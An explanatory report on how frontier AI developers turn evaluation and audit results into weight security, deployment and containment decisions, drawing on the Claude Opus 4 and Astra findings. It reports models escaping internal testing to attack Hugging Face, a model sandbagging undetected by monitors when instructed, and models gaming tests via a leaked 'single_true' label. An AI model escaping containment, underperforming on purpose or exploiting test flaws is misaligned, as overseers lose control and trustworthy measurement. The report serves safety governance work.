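# How evaluation and audit results set security and access controls for frontier AI models

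## What is protected, from whom, and what the tests measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or giving useful help with a biological weapon. They also check how well their protections work. The results affect how strongly a company guards the model against theft, whom it lets use the model, and what the model is allowed to access while staff train and test it. Most of this work follows policies that the companies wrote for themselves. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, state in advance which protections a model needs if it has certain abilities.

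Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, is very good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. It stays within the limits its developer sets, even when breaking them would help it finish a task. The filters meant to stop customers from getting exploits out of it are weak, and a competent intruder could enter the server that stores its files. The developer needs a different kind of test for each of these four properties, and can easily know one while knowing nothing about the other three.

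### Model weights

Heron, like any large language model, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them, and their final values encode the abilities the model gained in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because a single set of files holds the result of all the spending on development. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

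RAND also had a practical reason for focusing on weights. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it and leave with it. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a developer has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them, and most work with the weights doesn't require anyone to read the whole set.

Someone who steals a model can escape the developer's deployment safeguards: the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that apply while the developer serves the model. Filters and monitoring are separate software on the developer's machines, so requests to a copy running elsewhere never pass through them. The developer trains refusals into the weights, so the thief gets those too, but can train them out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) judged that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, could almost certainly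 remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. At GPT-4's reported cost, that is less than $780,000. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the thief could then distribute the stripped model at scale.

The same holds for weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

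RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A leak need not involve a break-in, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported. With no confirmed thefts to cite, the argument for guarding weights rests mostly on what a thief could do with them.

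### Three routes to harm

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, told developers to plan for threats from insiders such as staff and contractors, outsiders such as users and state hackers, and the model itself. This list sorts threats by who acts, but sorting them by what happens is more useful for choosing controls, because an employee might steal the weights or misuse a legitimate login, and those two acts need largely different defences.

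Theft of weights is the simplest case. An intruder who copies Heron's weights can use its skill at writing exploits indefinitely, and the developer cannot revoke that access. Weight security guards against theft by giving very few people access to the files, letting programs use the weights through interfaces that resist copying, and monitoring for insider threats. RAND defines five levels of weight security according to the attackers each should stop.

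People with authorised access can misuse a model without breaking in. For example, a customer with a valid account asks Heron for an exploit, and its weak filters let the answer through. RAND explicitly excluded misuse of legitimate interfaces from its study, and even perfect server security would not stop this customer. The relevant controls are deployment safeguards, usage limits and access tiers, which give a defined group of users a defined set of abilities after a defined check. Anthropic gave the example of biology abilities that could help cancer research but also do harm, which a developer might make available to a few vetted researchers. Anthropic's policy also covered misuse by its own staff, so it promised automated detection for internal use too.

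The model itself can also be the threat if it acts without authorisation. Suppose Heron, working on an internal test, breaks into a machine that nobody told it to touch. The control for this is containment, which limits what the model can reach during training, testing and internal use. Shevlane and colleagues proposed isolated machines, tight control over network access and tools, and a way to disable the model's actions quickly. The threat was somewhat speculative in 2023 but no longer is. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe how in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

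These routes can overlap. A customer could use Heron to write an exploit that breaks into Heron's own server. A model could also copy its own weights to an outside machine, which is both theft and unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed a model in its top risk level for autonomy if, among other things, the model could get its own weights out "under current prevailing security". Under that definition, the same model might reach the top level at one company but not at another with better security.

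Early documents from Anthropic and OpenAI use "containment" more broadly, to include the risks of merely possessing a model, such as theft. The narrower sense, which covers only restrictions on a running model, is more convenient because protecting a stored model is a different task.

### Four kinds of assessment

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testers to start with the decision that somebody has to make, then identify the threat, then the abilities the threat requires, and finally set the score at which an ability counts as dangerous. In its worked example, a decision maker must allow or forbid the deployment of a system that might let programmers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure. Heron's developer has more than one decision to make, so it needs more than one kind of evidence.

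A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to perform at its best. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines having an ability as, roughly, usually succeeding if the model tried. Testers therefore have to make sure the model tries, because a refusal would look like inability. OpenAI planned to run these tests on models without mitigations, including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, because a determined thief would also remove the mitigations and fine-tune the model for that misuse.

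The result indicates how much protection the model needs. A high score is better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps considerably improved its performance. More recently, models have increasingly been able to distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

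A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, for instance whether it respects limits. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue for measuring such tendencies separately from capabilities, and found that adding them to capability scores improved predictions of how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' rates of unsafe choices and a common rating of general ability, which gives some support to the idea that a model like Heron could exist. Claude 4 Sonnet, a highly rated model, made unsafe choices much less often than most of the models rated above it.

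Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to find out how it would act when deployed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* criticises the practice of describing a scenario to a model and inferring its behaviour from its answer. Shevlane and colleagues had similarly argued that a model's claim not to mind being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Testers need to give the model tools and a task in which overstepping its limits would benefit it.

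A propensity result can inform containment, which is how much freedom to give the model in internal work. It is a bad reason to relax weight security. Heron behaves well as its developer trained it, but a thief can retrain it or simply order it to write exploits.

A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse of the deployed model, so these protections stay on during the test. Anthropic wanted world-class experts to attack the complete system for at least many dozens of hours per subject and fail to get anything that would significantly help cause a catastrophe. The result informs whether to release the model and to whom. It applies only to the form of release that the experts attacked. Anthropic noted that a model with dangerous abilities might never pass if customers could fine-tune it freely or download the weights.

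The remaining kind, the security audit, examines whether an organisation's defences against theft and unauthorised access exist and work. Without having to question Heron, the auditor checks the server, the staff accounts, the logs, and whether one employee acting alone can change the systems that run the model. The result helps determine whether the developer can safely keep the weights where they are and continue training. The literature also uses "audit" in other senses. Shevlane and colleagues use "external model audit" for an independent evaluation of the model, and OpenAI used "audits" for third-party checks of its test results, neither of which would have found Heron's bad server.

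| Assessment | Heron's result | Decision it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Writes strong exploits | How much protection the model needs | Whether the existing protection works |
| Propensity evaluation | Keeps to its limits | How much freedom to allow in internal work | Conduct in untested settings, or after a thief retrains it |
| Safeguard test | Filters fail | Whether to release, and to whom | Whether an intruder can take the weights |
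| Security audit | Server is easy to enter | Whether to keep training and storing the model there | What customers can get out of it |

Fixing one weakness does not fix the others. If the developer withdraws Heron from all customers, the intruder can still find the weights on the server, and customers can still get exploits if the developer moves the weights to a better server but keeps selling access. Even the good propensity result provides limited assurance. Shevlane and colleagues expected a model's conduct to be the hardest thing to give assurance about, because the assurance has to hold across many different settings. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misbehavior, and Heron's exploit score alone could put it in that class.

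### The 2023 proposal and the first frameworks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. Developers already tested models for bias and truthfulness, and the paper proposed that they also test for extreme risks and use the results in decisions about training, deployment and information security. The idea had other sources too. Anthropic modelled its policy on a scheme that Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, was developing with the testing group ARC Evals. That group later became METR, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR with introducing the concept of such policies.

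Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It set one group of measures for storing a model's weights and another for deploying the model. If a test showed that a model was close to the next danger level and the storage measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once. Under these rules, storing a model on Heron's server would have stopped the project before anyone discussed customers.

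OpenAI followed in December with a scheme that scored each model with and without mitigations. It used the score without mitigations to guide security and the score with them to decide deployment. If Heron could develop high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, which was part of OpenAI's definition of "high" cyber risk, OpenAI would have had to harden its security. The weak filters change little, so Heron would probably score "high" with mitigations too, and OpenAI allowed deployment only at "medium" or below. It still allowed further development at "high". OpenAI made good conduct a formal condition only at the next level, "critical", where it also required dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks that dangerous unless explicitly told to.

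Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* separated security mitigations, which guard against the theft of weights, from deployment mitigations, which manage access and misuse. It left AI systems that act against people to future versions, so it covered two of the three routes, theft and misuse, but not unauthorised action by the model.

Companies have rewritten these documents repeatedly since then; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve covered deployment safeguards and eleven covered the security of weights. Only nine contained capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that a developer can compare test results against.

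## How a test result becomes a finding that a threshold is reached

Developers have to decide whether test results, which are mostly numbers, show that a model has reached a capability threshold written in words. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A score on a virology quiz is not enough to establish whether a model has that ability. The developer has to infer it from the score, and the inference can go wrong at several steps.

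### From threat model to sign-off

The argument starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, what they would have to do, and where they would get stuck without help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, presents the hypothesis that novices trying to make a known biological weapon get stuck mainly on laboratory skills, especially those learned by practice. OpenAI therefore tests whether its models can troubleshoot laboratory work. If the hypothesis is wrong, a model could do badly on these tests and still be dangerous. Anthropic was less sure about this bottleneck. Most of the experts it surveyed thought practical know-how was important, but some thought others overstated it as a barrier.

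The developer then chooses tests that fit the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes several approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which require different amounts of effort. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop there. A developer can also test the particular skills that experts consider bottlenecks. The most demanding approach is to simulate a large part of the attack, for example by asking novices to attempt it with and without the model. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. Such trials were rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one at Anthropic and none at six other developers.

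Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by giving it tools, letting it work for longer, studying its failures and rewriting the prompts. Where possible, testers use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Refusals can make a large difference to a score. On a set of 60 questions about practical know-how in making biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many of the rest. Counting every refusal as a success raised the score to 90%, above OpenAI's 80% line for concern. Removing refusals is not always enough, however. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the finished model did better than the helpful-only version, so testing only the helpful-only version would have underestimated the finished model.

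Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1 on questions about creative biology, but scored 0.81 when only the best of its 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. In hacking, however, an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so the best of several attempts is a fair measure of the danger.

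A score also needs a baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic set its baseline at that average, and OpenAI set its own at about 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model scoring 25% would therefore exceed Anthropic's baseline but not OpenAI's. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, describes a way to condense many results into a single capability level. Testers choose a cut-off success rate in advance, say 10%, and plot the model's success rate against task difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to the cut-off, and testers can compare it with the level that each threat model requires.

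Experts then judge what the numbers mean, and some of their evidence is not numerical. For example, in a test with no pass mark, staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude as a weapons developer might. They then wrote a report on whether releasing the model without stronger protections would meaningfully increase the risk.

Finally, someone has to approve the finding. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. This helps objectivity, but the company that wants to release the model still makes the final decision.

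### Reached, not reached, cannot rule out

A developer can come to one of three findings. "Reached" means that it has positive evidence of the dangerous ability. "Not reached" means that the model did badly enough, under good elicitation, for the developer to be confident that the ability is missing. "Cannot rule out" covers everything in between. Anthropic built this division into its tests, calling a test "rule-out" if a low score can show that a model is below the threshold and "rule-in" if a high score can show that the model has crossed it. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests typically involve human trials and so are harder to build and run. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled the ability out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant that Anthropic needed more evidence.

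Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stronger protection if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might protect a model before confirming that it is over the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the expected loss from leaving such a model unprotected, and *C* the cost of protecting it. If the protection works, it is worth having whenever *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, that is, whenever *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. If the loss is fifty times the cost, the developer should protect the model at any probability above 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can reliably estimate the loss from an engineered pandemic. Unnecessary protection is also easier to reverse than a failure to protect, since a developer can remove a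 filter but cannot recall stolen weights.

### Alert thresholds

Even a correct finding is of limited use if the protection takes a year to build. An alert threshold is a lower score that tells the developer to start work, so that the protection is ready before the model reaches the capability threshold. Its position depends on how fast the ability is growing and how long the work takes:

alert score = capability threshold × 2^(−build time ÷ doubling time)

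Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, measures hacking ability by the length of task that a model can complete alone, in hours of an expert's time. It sets the capability threshold at 16 hours, and the measured length doubles every four months. If a control takes twelve months to build, the length doubles three times in that period, so work must begin when the model reaches one eighth of the threshold, or 2 hours. If a control takes six months, the length doubles one and a half times, so the alert to begin work is set at about 35% of the threshold, or 5.7 hours.

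| Time to build the control | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of the threshold | 25% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | about 6% |

The doubling time in this example is realistic for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete autonomously had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

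The developer should also allow for the gap between tests. If it tests every three months, a model could exceed the alert score the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. A control that takes twelve months to put in place therefore needs fifteen months' notice, which lowers the alert score to about 7% of the threshold, or 1.2 hours. The formula works only for measures that can keep doubling, such as task length, and not for percentage scores, which cannot double once they are above 50%.

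Companies have used similar but less precise alerts. Anthropic set a "checkpoint" for autonomy at the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4, it judged that the model did not need the stronger protections but warned that near-future models might, giving it time to build and test them.

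OpenAI's cyber findings show how little time there can be between one finding and the next. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. A twelve-month project that began with the High finding would have been half finished by then.

### Claude Opus 4

In its uplift trial for Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, and Anthropic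 reported margins of 11 to 13 points on these averages. It calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic sensibly considered it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. An uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an average of 70%, only seven points above the actual result, and the margin on that result was 13 points. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that small group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 3.15.

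The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, the upper line, however capable the model was. The control group scored 25%, and as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, five times that is 125%. The highest possible uplift was 4, so the trial could only clear the model or leave the question open.

The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the long virology tasks, just over the rule-in line of 0.80, and 0.72 on the other, in the middle zone. Deloitte's staff found substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's line of 27 and the 18 that the older Sonnet 3.7 had managed. In another test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past DNA suppliers' screening. They sometimes did one or the other, but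 never both. Every participant in the uplift trial, including those who had help from Opus 4, made at least one critical error.

This evidence does not establish that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice build a weapon, and Anthropic did not claim that it did. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stronger set of protections, which included tighter controls on the weights. It was confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, and that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections.

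### Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems have extra defences that make flaws difficult to exploit.

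On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The announcement gave no scores. Without waiting for better evidence, OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September.

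One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for steps along the way and full credit if any of five attempts runs code of the attacker's choosing. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model.

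The perfect score was weaker evidence than it looked. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different V8 flaw that was already public, and exploited that instead. This took skill, but a model that relies on remembered flaws may do much worse on new ones. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's lower score is more convincing, and the two new scores still show a sevenfold rise from one model to the next. A developer that tests only finished models could therefore get very little warning from an alert threshold. While working on the second set, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

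Neither set tests the threshold's main requirement, finding unknown flaws in real products and exploiting them without help. To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, ordinary research tools and a goal. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took at most 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

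This is strong evidence of the ability that OpenAI was worried about, but it less clearly meets the threshold as written. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described results for one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested Astra separately on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, and Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. OpenAI and Irregular evidently either defined "hardened" somewhat differently or tested different targets. The finding that the threshold was reached was therefore a cautious judgement.

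### Scores that are too low or too high

A finding of "not reached" can be wrong if something lowered the model's scores. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because more fine-tuning, longer runs or better supporting software might bring out abilities that its testers missed. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the company's monitors failed to detect it. OpenAI did not report that Astra sandbags without being told to, and in other tests Astra kept to its limits better than Sol did. But developers partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow an instruction about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48% for Sol.

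Sandbagging does not threaten the cyber finding, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by trying less hard. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. Astra fell short on all four current tests for that level. In one, it had to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter various mammals' cells, and its best score was 0.45, below the cutoff of 0.75. The gap is wide, but OpenAI calls the cutoff preliminary and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

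High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra's recall of the V8 flaw is an example of contamination, meaning that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training data. Anthropic found that models could do very well on some computational biology tasks by searching the literature instead of doing the analysis. A flaw in the test can have the same effect. One of OpenAI's protein tests was meant to hide how many of five candidates were correct, but some early versions of Astra inferred the number from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test.

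A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a safer one. Anthropic considered SecureBio's virology test saturated by the time of Opus 4, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average and Anthropic had judged that model safe to release under its ordinary protections. A high score on a saturated test is weak evidence that a model has reached a threshold, but the test can no longer rule that out.

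Test results are also only indirect evidence of actual harm. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with the model. However, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a series of such tasks. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about Astra, but it is a good reason not to treat a written plan as equivalent to a weapon. Anthropic accepted that text-based trials such as its own were much weaker proxies for real-world tasks. The gap between test and harm is smaller in hacking, where an exploit that works on the official version of a browser needs little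 further work before it can be used in an attack.

### Acting under doubt

A company's incentives have the most influence on a finding where the threshold is ambiguous. Phrases such as "significantly help" leave a good deal to interpretation, and in 2025 Anthropic said there was no "bright line" at which its autonomy thresholds became concerning. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. Declaring this would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk if the company held back.

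The Opus 4 decision went against this incentive, but Anthropic had already done much of the work on the stronger protections, so the cautious finding required comparatively little extra work. This is another argument for alert thresholds, because a company that prepares early has less reason to explain away an unwelcome result. Anthropic's own remedy was a regular Risk Report that sets out the overall risk and the reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that the company will still largely be assessing itself.

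A developer that adds protections before it is sure a model has reached a threshold may delay the model and block legitimate work unnecessarily. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it warned customers that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious link to security. Within weeks, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic said its filters might occasionally block harmless questions, and that it could loosen or remove the protections if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

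That last option requires a test that can show the model is below the threshold, and fewer tests can still do so. Astra scored above OpenAI's cutoffs on three of its four tests for the High level in biology, but two of those three may be saturated. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies with human participants could change that decision. Without such results, "cannot rule out" could become the standard finding for every new model, and the protections would stay in place regardless of the test results.

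## Security levels for model weights

A developer's promise to protect model weights means little unless the developer says which attackers it expects to stop, because defences that stop a hobbyist with a downloaded hacking tool may not slow down a foreign intelligence agency. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorted attackers into five classes and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each level should stop. The levels alone do not determine which models need which protection.

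### Five classes of attacker

RAND labels its classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A skilled criminal gang that uses the same attack on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. If the gang concentrates on one AI company, the operation is OC3. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

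| Level | Operations it should stop | Who might run them | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers attacking at random | None specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Professional hackers working alone, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | None specified |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
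| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states | 8 |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a team can also use infrastructure and access that its government built up over decades.

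RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop most operations in its class, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so.

### From 38 attack vectors to five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors. Each is a method that can bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to taking over the site by military force, and include bribing staff and tapping cables. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

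The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND used the scores to build a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimated a system would need. A measure against a vector went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. For example, if a vector scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it belonged in SL4. Eight vectors were out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

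The scores refer to a single operation, but a company may face many. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent operations succeeds is 64%.

RAND adjusted the benchmarks in further rounds of consultation, because some measures work only in combination and others provide a backup when one fails. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic points at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle this, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The upper benchmarks therefore rely much more on informed guesses than the lower ones do.

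A security level describes which attackers fail to get the weights, and the benchmark is only RAND's estimate of how to stop them. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, installs every measure in the SL3 benchmark but forgets an old copy of the weights on a test server. A criminal gang can still steal the weights, so the developer does not have SL3. Another company might stop the same gang with a somewhat different set of measures.

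The layers in the table follow from this focus on outcomes. If an attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 11% with two layers, 1.2% with four and about 0.015% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all eight, an attacker who takes over that account has only one layer to get through.

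### Which attack each control blocks

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights. This stops attackers from bypassing a well-guarded server to steal a copy from a less protected one. At SL2, weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops, and the company searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't freely make more copies. These restrictions were not yet universal in May 2025, when Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

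Two-person authorisation blocks a thief who has stolen one employee's login, and an employee acting alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which anyone who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Two employees can still defeat this control by working together, or one can by deceiving the other. RAND points out that spies recruiting an employee rarely need to reveal whom they work for, and can invent a purpose that fits the employee's beliefs, such as making the company more transparent.

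Allowlists block malicious programs by letting only approved software run. They help less against flaws in approved programs, and they cover only machines that the company manages. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The SL5 standard is much stricter about machines that can read the weights directly. Staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. These rules still leave room for what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an intruder gets data out by chaining together approved operations that are each harmless alone.

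Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the server could then read them. Confidential computing, or encryption in use, decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the server cannot read. The hardware can also prove to a remote party that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and chip makers leave physical attacks on the chip out of their threat models.

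Insider screening is meant to guard against bribery, blackmail and trained agents who apply for jobs. The SL5 standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each level. Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. But screening is far from reliable. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and private companies have weaker vetting powers than the agencies that employed her.

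An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside, so an intruder cannot reach the weights over the internet. RAND reserves complete isolation for SL5. Attackers can still get in through routes such as infected portable devices and compromised suppliers, or pick up the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Isolation therefore also needs physical defences, such as shielded rooms and a ban on wireless devices.

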